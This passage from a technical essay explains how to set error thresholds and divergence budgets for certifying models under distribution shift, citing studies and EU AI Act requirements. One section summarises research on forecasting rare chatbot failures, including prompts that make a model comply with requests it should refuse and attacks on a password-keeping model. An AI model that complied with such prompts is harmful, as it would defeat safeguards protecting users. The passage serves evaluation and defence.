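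Limits tied to a model's own test error are useful in some cases. For example, if a company has hired enough staff to correct errors on 2% of cases, an increase of a few points causes trouble whatever the absolute level. But an absolute limit is the better default for deciding whether a model is good enough to use.

Setting the threshold as a multiple of another system's cost avoids the problem, provided that every candidate is held to the same baseline. If the existing system has an error rate of 5%, "at most twice the existing error" means a 10% limit. The queueing study used roughly this kind of threshold, about twice the average cost of the scheduling policies.

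The baseline's performance can change under the shift too. If the new cases are harder for every system, a fixed limit can rule out a model that is still the best available. The analyst can instead run both systems on the same test cases and define the loss as the model's error minus the baseline's, which is −1, 0 or 1 for each case. A threshold of 0 then marks the point where the model stops beating the baseline.

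Suppose that only the new model is wrong on 1% of cases, only the old system is wrong on 4%, and both are wrong on another 1%. The new model's error rate is 2% and the old system's is 5%. The smallest shift that makes them equal doubles the cases that only the new model gets wrong and halves those that only the old system gets wrong, apart from a small common factor that keeps the total at one. Its size is

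−ln( 1 − (√0.04 − √0.01)² ) = −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010 nats

After this shift, both systems have an error rate of about 3%. The new model has lost its advantage, but its error rate is still far below 10%. This threshold is therefore useful for deciding whether to replace the old system, but much less useful for deciding whether the new one is safe.

### Deriving 10% from costs

Suppose that the 2% classifier sends customers' requests to the right department of a company. A clerk who does this by hand costs €2 per request and makes no mistakes. Each request that the classifier misroutes costs €20 to put right. If the classifier's error rate is q, its errors cost 20q euros per request on average, so it is cheaper than the clerk as long as

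20q < 2, or q < 0.10

More generally, if each use saves an amount b and each error costs an amount c, the break-even error rate is

r = b / c

At its test error of 2%, the classifier costs €0.40 per request and saves the company €1.60. At 10% it saves nothing. The break-even point is the most lenient threshold that this company could sensibly choose, and small changes to the story move it:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
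|---|---|
| The company wants to keep at least half of the €1.60 saving | 6% |
| Running the classifier costs €0.40 per request | 8% |
| The clerk must also sort every misrouted request, at €2 each | 9.1% |
| The clerk misroutes 3% of requests as well | 13% |

The derivation assumes that errors still cost €20 on average after the shift, which can easily be false. Suppose that nine out of ten misrouted requests cost €5 each, while the tenth is an urgent complaint that costs €155. The average is €20 on the test distribution, but a shift could raise it by making urgent complaints more common.

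When some errors cost much more than others, the loss should be the cost rather than the error rate, here with a threshold of €2 per request. The smallest shift that reaches this threshold makes the urgent errors about six times as common and hardly changes the frequency of the others. Its KL divergence is 0.012 nats, compared with 0.084 for the smallest shift that reaches the 10% error limit, and the classifier's error rate under it is 3.1%. With a budget of 0.05 nats, the classifier would pass a test based on error rate even though a shift well inside the budget makes it more expensive than the clerk.

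### Thresholds in published studies

Published error thresholds vary widely, so there is no single value to borrow from the research literature. The last column below puts them on a common scale by applying the plain binary formula, which none of these studies used for the thresholds shown.

| Study and task | Ordinary error | Threshold | Binary stability value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues, illustration with 200 points | 1% | 30% | 0.78 |
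| Blanchet and colleagues, income | 17–18% | 40% | 0.13–0.15 |
| Blanchet and colleagues, public health insurance | 29–33% | 40% | 0.01–0.03 |
| Namkoong and colleagues, doctor visits | about 15% | about 44% | 0.23–0.24 |

Blanchet and colleagues use the same 40% error threshold for every task in their comparison of input variables. This is more than double the ordinary error of the income models but only 7 to 11 percentage points above that of the insurance models, so a far smaller shift is enough for the insurance models to reach it. They don't derive the threshold from a cost or a user's requirement.

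That is less of a fault than it sounds, because they wanted to find which variables each model is most sensitive to, and any threshold that separates the variables will do for that. Namkoong and colleagues also needed a threshold only to compare models.

As limits for certification, though, these numbers look much too high. With two possible answers, always giving the more common one is wrong at most half the time, and often much less. If 35% of people earn above the income cut-off, answering "no" for everyone has an error rate of 35%, so a model with an error rate of 40% is worse than that. Blanchet and colleagues' cross-entropy threshold of 3.0 equals the loss from giving the correct answer a probability of about 5% every time.

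Raising the threshold also makes the stability value harder to estimate when losses have long tails. Namkoong and colleagues proved that this holds for any estimator.

### What regulators and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act does not set a numerical error threshold either. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit assessment, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

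The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the level should suit the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art works like a baseline. If comparable systems keep their error rates below 5%, a provider may struggle to defend a 10% limit, even if its own costs would justify it.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, is more useful for setting a threshold. It requires that the risk remaining after safety measures "is judged to be acceptable", again without giving a number. It also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. So a provider chooses its own limit, but must choose it before testing and be able to connect it to that purpose.

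These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

Technical standards could eventually make "appropriate" more concrete, but the relevant ones are at an early stage. The German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on robustness on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, and lists the same date for the part on accuracy. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy standard is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set one error rate for both X-rays and loan applications. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026),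 a draft European standard, went out for comment in May 2026.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists the international ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, as published. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes the scope of the second part as how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties. Such a method can prove that error stays below a threshold, such as 10%, but someone must choose the threshold first.

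EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and expects them to maintain aviation's current level of safety. A developer would still have to translate that level into an error rate for a particular function, based on how much a wrong output contributes to an accident.

### Rare, severe failures

A limit on average loss allows disastrous losses if they are rare enough. With a limit of €2 per request, a loss of €1 million could occur up to twice in every million requests. A test set of 10,000 cases would almost certainly contain none of these losses, so they would not show up in its average.

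*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a similar example for chatbots. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test with a million prompts would probably miss such prompts, but a deployment that handles ten billion would receive about a hundred of them.

One approach is to give each input a risk score, which measures how close the model comes to failing on it. The one-in-N score is the score that one input in N exceeds. If N is the number of inputs the model will handle in use, the one-in-N score is roughly the worst score to expect.

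It would be natural to hope that a small divergence keeps the one-in-N score from changing much. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that it does not, by constructing two distributions that are almost identical in both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance but have very different one-in-N scores. The construction works as follows:

1. Under P, the share of inputs with a score above t is e^−t. The one-in-N score is therefore ln N.
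2. Choose any gap G, as large as you like.
3. To form Q, take a fraction 2/N of the inputs and raise their scores by ln N + G. Leave the rest alone.
4. At least 2 inputs in N now score above ln N + G, so the one-in-N score has risen by at least G.

The Wasserstein distance is small because only a tiny fraction of inputs moves. It is at most

W₁(P, Q) ≤ 2(ln N + G) / N

For the KL divergence, the ratio Q/P is slightly below 1 for scores under ln N + G, and these inputs add nothing positive to the sum. Above that point the ratio is about 1 + 2e^G, which can be enormous. But KL uses only the logarithm of the ratio, and at most 3 inputs in N have scores that high under Q. This gives

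D(Q‖P) ≤ (3/N) · ln(1 + 2e^G)

Both bounds shrink to zero as N grows, while the gap stays at G or more. With N = 1,000,000 and G = 10, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8, although the KL divergence is at most 0.00003 nats and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.00005. The average score rises from 1 to 1.00005, so a certificate on the average would hardly change. But scores above 23.8, which occurred about once in 22 billion inputs under P, now occur at least twice in a million.

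It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for severe failures, either on the one-in-N score or on the probability of a severe failure. The probability is simpler if people can agree on what counts as severe. The loss is then 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise, and the binary formula applies.

However, any KL budget large enough to cover an ordinary change in the mix of cases is too large to guarantee a tail limit on very rare, severe failures. Suppose these failures happen once in a million cases and the limit is once in 100,000. The stability value is then about 0.000014 nats. A budget of 0.05 nats, at which the 2% classifier passed, would let the failures rise to about 6,400 in a million.

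A tail limit needs a distance that constrains the tail directly, and Schwarzer and Niekum describe two. The first caps how much more common high scores can become. If every high score is at most ten times as common in use as in testing, the one-in-a-million score in use is at most the one-in-ten-million score in testing. In the example above, the score would rise from 13.8 to at most 16.1. The cap also excludes their construction, in which the highest scores become about 44,000 times as common. The second limits the largest movement of any single score instead of the average movement. If no score can move by more than 2, the one-in-N score can't either.

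This requires knowing the one-in-ten-million score in testing, which is also hard to determine. Few test sets are that large, so analysts have to extrapolate from the highest scores they observe. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a common extrapolation method, which fits a straight line to the highest scores on a logarithmic scale. Using real prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset, they measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models.

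Distribution shift makes the forecast less accurate. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret, and drawing the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack raised the average squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Fine-tuning the model to make the forecast accurate reduced the error about 59-fold, but this requires samples from the shifted distribution. I would not certify a model against rare disasters based on such a forecast alone. Building a safeguard that limits the damage from each failure seems a better use of effort.

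### Fixing the threshold before computing the certificate

With a budget of 0.10 nats, the 2% classifier has a worst-case error rate of 10.9% and fails at a threshold of 10%. Someone who sees that result before setting the threshold might decide that 11% is tolerable, and the classifier would then pass. Any model can pass this way, so a threshold chosen after seeing the result provides no assurance.

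The analyst should therefore write down the threshold and the reasons for it before computing the worst-case risk or the stability value. For the request classifier, the record would include the loss, the €2 saving, the €20 cost per error, the assumption that the clerk makes no mistakes, and the name of whoever accepted the 10% limit. If some errors are much worse than others, it would also include a separate limit for those. The analyst should apply the same thresholds to every candidate model.

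The threshold can change later if the facts behind it change. If the company becomes able to correct misrouted requests for €16 instead of €20, the break-even error rate rises to 12.5%, and the classifier now passes with a budget of 0.10 nats. This revision is legitimate because the new figure would be valid however the classifier had performed.

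## Setting the divergence budget

With a 10% threshold, the 2% classifier passes if the budget is below 0.084 nats and fails if it is above. Budgets on either side of that value can be right, depending on what the analyst wants to protect against. An analyst who allows only for the limited size of the test set might set the budget at 0.001 nats, while one who wants to protect every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population has to allow some shifts of 1.6 nats.

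### What a nat means

Few people have any intuition for nats, but a KL divergence has a simple interpretation as the size of a coincidence. Suppose the population stays the same, and the classifier receives m random cases from P. By bad luck, 10% or more of its answers might be wrong. Large-deviations theory, which studies how fast the probability of an unusual average falls as the sample grows, gives the approximation

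Pr( average loss of m cases ≥ r ) ≈ exp( −m · S(r) )

where S(r) is the stability value. The right-hand side is never too low, and its exponent becomes accurate as m grows, but it can be several times too high. For the 2% classifier and a 10% threshold:

| Cases in the batch | Errors needed | Formula | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 43% | 18% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.5% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.022% | 0.0034% |

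Each extra case multiplies the formula's value by exp(−0.084), or about 0.92. If the stability value were ten times as large, a tenth as many cases would make the same coincidence equally unlikely.

This explains the unit, but it can't be used to set the budget. The formula describes chance variation in samples from an unchanged population, whereas a company that starts selling in a new country is dealing with a different population. There is also no natural choice of m for a model that will run for years. The formula is more useful for calculating how soon monitoring could detect a shift.

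### Allowing for sampling error

The smallest budgets allow only for the fact that a test set is a sample. If the true error rate is p and the test set of n cases shows p̂, the divergence between the two is roughly

kl(p̂‖p) ≈ (p̂ − p)² / ( 2p(1 − p) )

The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n, so 2n times this divergence behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. That is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, which stays below 3.84 with 95% probability. The budget is therefore

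ρ = 3.84 / (2n)

For n = 2,000 this is about 0.001 nats. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version for smooth f-divergences. It multiplies the budget by the second derivative f″(1), which is 1 for KL, and uses more degrees of freedom when the analyst estimates several quantities at once.

Suppose the classifier made 40 errors on the 2,000 test cases. Reweighting those cases within the budget can produce any error rate from 1.4% to 2.6%, which is close to the ordinary 95% confidence interval. So the budget supports a claim about the true error rate on P, but not about next year's data.

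The two are easy to confuse because the calculation looks the same in both cases. The analyst draws a ball around the test data, finds the worst distribution inside it and reports a worst-case error rate. The 2% classifier easily passes this test at a 10% threshold, but the result does not certify its stability under the CLINC shift, which at 0.083 nats is about 86 times as large as the budget. A sampling budget would be that large only if the test set had just 23 cases.

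The budget's dependence on n shows the mistake. Ten times as much test data makes the budget ten times smaller, but collecting more of last year's cases doesn't make next year's cases more similar to them. For this reason, Blanchet, Li and colleagues distinguish a radius that guards against sampling error, which should shrink to zero as the sample grows, from one that guards against a real shift, which also depends on how much risk the user accepts. They note that choosing the second radius is "not purely a statistical problem".

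The large-deviations formula leads to the same conclusion. With 2,000 test cases, the chance that sampling error alone accounts for a divergence of 0.05 nats is around exp(−100). Blanchet, Li and colleagues discuss a proof that a KL ball of fixed radius gives the least conservative certificate if the chance of understating the loss has to fall exponentially with the sample size, but they consider that requirement too pessimistic for ordinary statistical inference. A fixed budget therefore makes sense as protection against distribution shift rather than sampling error.

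A Wasserstein radius for sampling error can be set strictly or leniently. The strict method uses a concentration bound, a theorem that limits how far a sample is likely to lie from its population, to make the ball large enough to contain P itself with high probability. But for data with d dimensions, the distance between sample and population shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so with 10 variables, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. The lenient method, which comes from statistical inference, requires only that the ball contain some distribution with the correct value of the quantity being estimated, such as a regression coefficient. If the ball is defined by the squared distance each case moves, this radius shrinks like 1/n. The chi-squared budget above is also lenient, because it only has to include a reweighting of the test set with the true error rate, not P itself.

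A strict radius can also require facts that nobody has. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a certified radius depends on properties of the unknown distribution. The problem is easier when the outcome is a single number in a known range. For that case, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that a corrected forecast needs a radius of

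ε = range × [ error in the correction + √( ln(4/α) / (2m) ) ]

to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, where m is the number of simulated outcomes. They apply their method to power outages, with durations capped at 48 hours. With 1,000 simulated outcomes and 90% confidence, the second term alone comes to 2.1 hours. Both terms vanish with enough data and simulation, so this radius again covers only estimation error.

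Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, object to fixed confidence levels for a different reason. They study how much robustness improves the results of decisions, such as how much stock to order, on new data. A little robustness greatly reduces the variance of the reward and has much less effect on its mean. They therefore use the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the existing data, to estimate both on new data at each level of robustness. The user then picks a level at which the variance has fallen a lot and the mean only a little. In their examples, the levels implied by 90% or 95% confidence made decisions very conservative, and the levels chosen this way were typically much smaller.

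This is good advice for choosing a decision, because a larger budget can lead to a better decision and there is a best value to look for. It doesn't work for certifying a fixed model, because a larger budget only raises the worst-case risk, so tuning for the best result would always give a budget of zero.

### Measuring past shifts

To cover a real change in P, an analyst can look at how much the data have changed before. The procedure has three steps:

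1. Pair past data sets that are about as far apart as testing and use will be. For a model tested this year and used next year, pair each year with the following one.
2. Estimate the divergence of the later data from the earlier data in each pair, using the same measure and the same variables as the certificate.
3. Set ρ at a high quantile of these divergences, or at the largest one if there are only a few.

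Hospitals or branches can take the place of years if the model will move to a new site. Suppose the company with the request classifier knows what share of its requests concerned refunds in each of the past five years:

| Year | Share of refund requests | KL divergence from the year before (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – |
| 2 | 12% | 0.002 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.005 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.019 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.007 |

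Setting the budget at the largest of the four changes gives 0.019 nats. If the next change is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, it has a 1/5 probability of exceeding this budget. With k past changes, the probability is 1/(k + 1). A 90% chance that the budget covers the next change therefore requires nine past changes, and a 95% chance requires 19, which is more than most organisations have on record. The assumption of equally likely ranks fails if there is a steady trend or a new kind of event, such as a pandemic.

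The budget of 0.019 nats covers only changes in the share of refund requests. Grouping cases can lower a divergence but never raise it, so the full distribution of requests may have changed by much more. The analyst should therefore use this budget only in a certificate that lets nothing else shift. Under that certificate, the share of refund requests could rise from 11% to 17.5%. If the classifier gets 10% of refund requests and about 1% of other requests wrong, its error rate at the higher share would be 2.6%. Putting 0.019 nats into the unrestricted formula gives 5.2%, which is too pessimistic if only the share of refund requests changes and unjustified if other things change too.

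Measuring more variables also makes it easier to mistake random differences between samples for shift. With K categories and n cases in each year, the estimated KL divergence averages about (K − 1)/n even if nothing has changed. For 100 categories and 2,000 cases a year, that is about 0.05 nats. If a category appears in the later year but not the earlier one, the estimate is infinite.

A measured divergence also overstates the danger when the shift has no particular direction. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of request, and over the next year each becomes, at random, 50% more or 50% less common. The KL divergence is about 0.13 nats, and the worst shift of that size would raise the classifier's error rate from 2% to 12.5%. But the random shift typically changes the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, because it affects right and wrong answers alike.

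Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, build a statistical model from shifts of this kind. The change from one site to another has a systematic part, such as a hospital's specialising in older patients, and a random part that makes many small groups slightly more or less common. One number, δ², describes the strength of the random part. If there is no systematic part, the difference between the two sites' sample averages of any quantity has a variance of

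( 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + δ² ) × (variance of the quantity)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. Since δ² is the same for every quantity, analysts can estimate it from variables such as age and sex, before they know any outcomes at the new site. In the example with 1,000 kinds of request, δ² is 0.00025. This approach gives a likely range for the error rate instead of a worst case. It suits a model that is moving to one more hospital of a familiar type, and would be dangerous if someone might be steering the shift towards the model's weaknesses.

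### Looking for hard regions in one data set

Many analysts have only one data set and no history. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) propose a budget for this situation in *Robust Validation*. They argue that future data may well shift as much as the existing data vary from one region to another.

They work with prediction sets, which list several plausible answers instead of giving one. The coverage of these sets is the share of cases in which the list contains the correct answer. If a miss counts as an error, coverage of 95% is the same as an error rate of 5%, and the two-outcome formulas apply. The estimator works as follows:

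1. Choose the target coverage, say 95%, and the smallest region worth protecting, say a third of the data.
2. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. In a simulation with ten input variables, Cauchois and colleagues drew 5,000.
3. Along each direction, consider every slab that contains at least a third of the validation cases. A slab consists of all cases whose position along the direction lies between two limits. Find the slab with the lowest coverage.
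4. Enlarge the prediction sets until the worst slab reaches 95% coverage in at least 95% of the directions.
5. Find the budget for which the worst-case formula would have required prediction sets of exactly this size, and call it ρ.

Suppose the enlarged sets cover 98% of all validation cases, so the miss rate is 2%. For an increase to 5%, the formula gives ρ = kl(0.05‖0.02), or about 0.016 nats.

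Searching thousands of directions is slow, so Cauchois and colleagues also try a shortcut. They split the validation data in half and use one half to fit a linear regression that predicts from the inputs how badly the model does. The regression gives a single direction in which cases get harder, and they search the other half of the data for the worst slab along that direction. Another variant replaces the regression with a classifier that separates the harder half of the cases from the easier half.

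Cauchois and colleagues tested all three ways of finding the direction on image test sets that other researchers had re-collected by following the original procedures as closely as they could, so any shift was unintended. They trained a standard image classifier on 70% of each original data set and used the remaining 30% for validation. Ordinary prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a 95% target, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a 90% target. The sets with an estimated budget had higher coverage for all three ways of finding the direction, and were not much larger.

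We can also use these figures to see how large a budget needs to be. If the ordinary sets met their targets on the original images, the miss rate rose from 5% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 10% to 20% on ImageNet. A shift that causes these increases must have a KL divergence of at least 0.038 nats on CIFAR-10 and 0.044 nats on ImageNet. So a budget of 0.01 nats is too small to cover even the shift that results from carefully trying to collect the same data again. With a budget of 0.044 nats, the 2% classifier has a worst-case error rate of 7.4%, so it still passes a 10% threshold.

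In another experiment, Cauchois and colleagues reweighted the test cases in nine regression data sets along the main direction in which the inputs varied. They set the budget at 0.01, roughly the median chi-squared divergence of these shifts. On five of the data sets, ordinary prediction intervals fell short of 95% coverage, while the robust ones exceeded it on average. The divergences for these five were all above the budget, ranging from 0.02 to 3.65. A budget can therefore be enough for a shift many times its size if the shift isn't chosen to increase the model's errors.

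The estimated ρ is the size of the smallest worst-case shift that does as much harm as the worst slab. It doesn't measure how far that slab is from the whole dataset. A slab with a third of the data has a KL divergence of ln 3, or 1.1 nats, from the whole, far more than the 0.016 nats in the example. The estimate also depends on the model, and a model that performs equally well in every slab gets a budget close to zero. Using one model's ρ to certify another would therefore be a mistake, as would giving each candidate its own budget. For certifying a single classifier, reporting the error rate in its worst slab is simpler and gives the same information.

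### Estimated, predicted and recalibrated radii

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to fit the radius more closely to the situation. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, start from estimates of how likely each variable is to change. One of their examples is a survey that predicts the risk of homelessness, where a new wording could change people's answers to some questions but not to others. For each numerical variable, an expert gives the probability c that the change will stay within ±u. For a variable with k categories, the expert gives the probability c that the answer will stay the same. The costs of changing a case, and the Wasserstein radius, are then

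- numerical variable: −ln(1 − c) / u per unit of change
- categorical variable: ln( c(k − 1) / (1 − c) ) per changed answer
- radius: −ln θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1

Suppose an expert expects reported income to stay within $100 of its old value with probability 90%, and the answer to a yes/no question to stay the same with probability 95%. A $100 change in income then counts as 2.30 toward the radius, and a changed answer counts as 2.94. With θ = 0.1, the radius is also 2.30. This allows the average income to change by $100, or 78% of people to change their answer, although the expert expected only 5% to do so. Limiting changed answers to 5% would require a θ of about 0.86.

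The expert's probabilities therefore determine how shifts in different variables are weighed against each other, but someone still has to choose θ. Sun and colleagues use the radius to train logistic regression models, and report up to 36% less calibration error on average than the best earlier method. This result supports using the radius for training, but it doesn't show that the shifts that occur will fall within it.

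Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a neural network to predict a new radius each day. The task was to invest in 20 large US companies, using data from January 2018 to June 2026. The radius was meant to contain the forecast error on 90% of days, but did so on only 75.5% of days in the test period. When Guo removed the part of the training objective that rewards calibration, coverage fell to zero.

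Guo attributes the shortfall to the method deliberately giving up some coverage for better returns and smaller radii. But removing the penalty on large radii left coverage at 75.3%, and removing the fine-tuning for investment decisions left it at 75.0%. A change in the market after the training period seems at least as plausible an explanation. Whatever the cause, a user who relied on the 90% target would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 2.5.

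Recalibrating often is another way to keep up with change. In the outage study, Zhou and colleagues used an Indianapolis electric utility's records from 2014 to 2024. From January 2017 on, they made a new decision every month, each time scaling the radius so that it would have achieved 90% coverage over the preceding 12 months. Twelve months contain a single storm season, so a radius tuned after a mild year may be too small for the next one. They judged the methods by regret, the extra cost compared with knowing the outages in advance. Their method had lower and more stable regret than ordinary Wasserstein methods over most of the period, but that is only indirect evidence about the radius.

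None of these radii comes with a formal guarantee for future data. A certificate's proof assumes that the true shift lies within ρ, and Long and colleagues make this assumption explicit by treating the budget as known. If ρ is estimated from old data, the proof still holds for every distribution inside the ball, but there is no proof that the next distribution will fall inside it. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues assumes independent calibration cases from the population being forecast, so it doesn't extend to a radius tuned on the past 12 months. Cauchois and colleagues prove that their estimator protects most slabs in the population they sampled, but call it "still heuristic" as a guide to future shifts.

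A shift that exceeds the budget may push coverage only slightly below the target. The prediction sets in the earlier example missed 2% of cases and had a budget of 0.016 nats for a 95% target. If the true shift were 0.05 nats, their coverage would still be at least 92.2%. A certificate should include the source of ρ so that readers can judge whether the next shift will stay within the budget.

### Choosing the smallest group to protect

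An analyst can avoid predicting the shift by choosing a share α of the population and requiring acceptable performance in every group that makes up at least that share. The shifted distributions covered are then those in which no case becomes more than 1/α times as common as before.

If a group can be any set of cases, the worst group of a given size contains as many of the errors as it can hold. Its error rate is p/α, up to a maximum of 100%, where p is the overall error rate and α is the group's share of the population. For the classifier with a 2% error rate, that is 4% for groups of half the population, 10% for a fifth and 40% for a twentieth. With a 10% threshold, the classifier passes if α is above 20%.

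People find a share of the population much easier to discuss than a number of nats, but converting the share into nats loses most of the advantage. A share of one fifth becomes a KL budget of ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The worst-case error rate rises from 10% under the share to 58% under the KL budget, because the KL budget doesn't limit the ratio Q/P.

Letting any set of cases be a group makes the result depend only on the test error, for the reason that Hu and colleagues gave. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, therefore define groups by chosen variables Z, such as age, race and medical history. Analysts don't have to list the groups in advance, so the method can find a combination that nobody thought of. It has two stages, repeated over several parts of the data:

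1. Set one part of the data aside. On the rest, train a model to predict the loss from Z. Any regression method will do.
2. In the part set aside, select the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss and average their predictions. Then add a correction, the average difference between the actual and predicted losses of the selected cases.

The analyst repeats this with each part set aside in turn and averages the results. With the correction, the estimate is essentially the actual average loss of the group the model picked out. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate even if the stage 1 model learns more slowly. But, as in the health-survey study, a poor model can miss the true worst group and make the classifier look safer than it is.

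Li and colleagues suggest basing α on the size of a real group that matters. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or over in every racial group. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the patients, so they set α = 5%. At this α, the squared prediction error was up to six times the average. Alternatively, an analyst can fix the acceptable loss and report the smallest α at which the model stays within it, which works like a stability value.

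In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested how well models classified satellite images into 62 types of land use. The training and validation images were from before 2014, and the test images were from 2016 to 2018. They compared three models pretrained on ImageNet with one based on CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. They defined groups by attributes such as an image's location, region and cloud cover, and in one version also by its correct label.

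| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy, Africa | Later loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

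Someone who chose by average validation loss would have picked the DenseNet with invariant training, a method meant to make models rely on patterns that hold everywhere. The CLIP-based model had the lowest worst-group loss on the same validation images, and its lead grew as α got smaller. In the later years, that model was best on every measure.

This is better evidence than most studies in this field offer, because the later images played no part in the estimate. But it is a single comparison of four models, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP-based model because earlier work had found it robust. They also used cross-entropy as the loss, and in Africa the models' losses differ by a factor of almost two while their accuracies differ by at most 7 percentage points, so much of the gap in loss probably comes from overconfident wrong answers.

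A group-based budget can't protect people who are missing from the data. Error estimates for small groups are also imprecise. With 2,000 test cases and α = 5%, the worst group has 100 cases, so a measured error rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

### Limits in physical units

When a device causes the expected change, its specification may already contain the budget. For example, a camera maker might guarantee that the red channel stays within 10% of its nominal strength, or an engineer might know that a camera mount can tilt by up to three degrees.

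Kumar and colleagues certify image classifiers against such changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. For a colour change, they multiply the red, green and blue channels by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, and rescale the image. The size of θ is the distance between the original and altered images. A 10% increase in red corresponds to θ_R = log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14, so the camera maker's guarantee translates into a Wasserstein budget of about 0.14.

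The budget limits the average change, so if the other images stay the same, a tenth of them can change by θ_R = 1.4, which makes their red channel about 2.6 times as strong. This is much more than the guarantee permits for any one image, so the certificate is stricter than it has to be.

Kumar and colleagues require that applying θ₁ and then θ₂ give the same image as applying θ₁ + θ₂. Colour changes in their parametrisation meet this requirement. Rotations meet it in principle, since angles add, but in practice each rotation crops a digital image's corners and blurs it slightly. If no allowed transformation turns one image into another, the distance between them is infinite. A new sensor that changes the colours and adds even slight noise is therefore outside every colour budget.

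An engineer can check a budget stated in physical units by photographing a colour chart with the new camera and seeing whether the camera stays within the limit. Nobody can do this for a budget of 0.05 nats. However, the certificate covers only one named kind of change, so it does not apply if the camera also starts to photograph different things.

### Which method to use

A model may need several of these budgets at once, for example a group share for changes in who the patients are and a limit on colour changes from a new scanner. Budgets in different measures can't be added together, so the analyst has to run a separate certificate for each, and these don't cover both changes happening together. A joint measure with penalties for both, like that of Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, does cover this case, but the analyst has to choose how to weight one change against the other. As with the threshold,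 the analyst should record each budget and its source before computing the certificate.

| Situation | Way to set the budget | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model will serve the same population as the test set | Chi-squared quantile divided by 2n, for KL | No protection if the population changes |
| Data exist from many earlier years or sites | High quantile of past divergences | Few past shifts; trends and new kinds of event |
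| There is one data set and no history | Worst region of the validation data | The budget depends on the model |
| Conditions change quickly and outcomes soon become known | Recalibration on recent months | Sudden changes |
| Experts know which variables are unreliable | Estimated probability of change for each variable | The overall level of robustness is still a free choice |
| Every group above a certain size has to be served well | Smallest share of the population, α | Groups missing from the data or not visible in Z |
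| A device has known tolerances | Limit in the device's own units | Covers only the named change |

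## Tying the budget to what monitoring can detect

All of those methods base the budget on how far the data are likely to move. It can also be based on how large a shift must be before monitoring detects it. Most organisations keep checking a model after deployment, and those checks should reveal a large shift. The certificate then has to cover only the shifts too small to detect, since monitoring covers the larger ones.

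The idea comes from macroeconomics, where many models assume that people know the true probabilities of events because they would eventually notice any mistake. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, object that this assumes people have infinite data. With finite data, some wrong models are hard to tell from the right one, so a cautious person makes decisions that work reasonably well under all of them.

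### From a test's error rates to a budget

To measure how hard it is to tell two distributions apart, Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, use a likelihood ratio test, which picks whichever distribution makes the observed sample more probable. The detection error probability is the average of its two error rates:

detection error probability = ½ [ Pr(picks Q when P is true) + Pr(picks P when Q is true) ]

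An error probability of 0.5 means the test does no better than a coin toss, and a value near 0 means it almost never fails. Hansen, Sargent and Wang set this probability at a level they consider reasonable and work back to the amount of robustness it implies.

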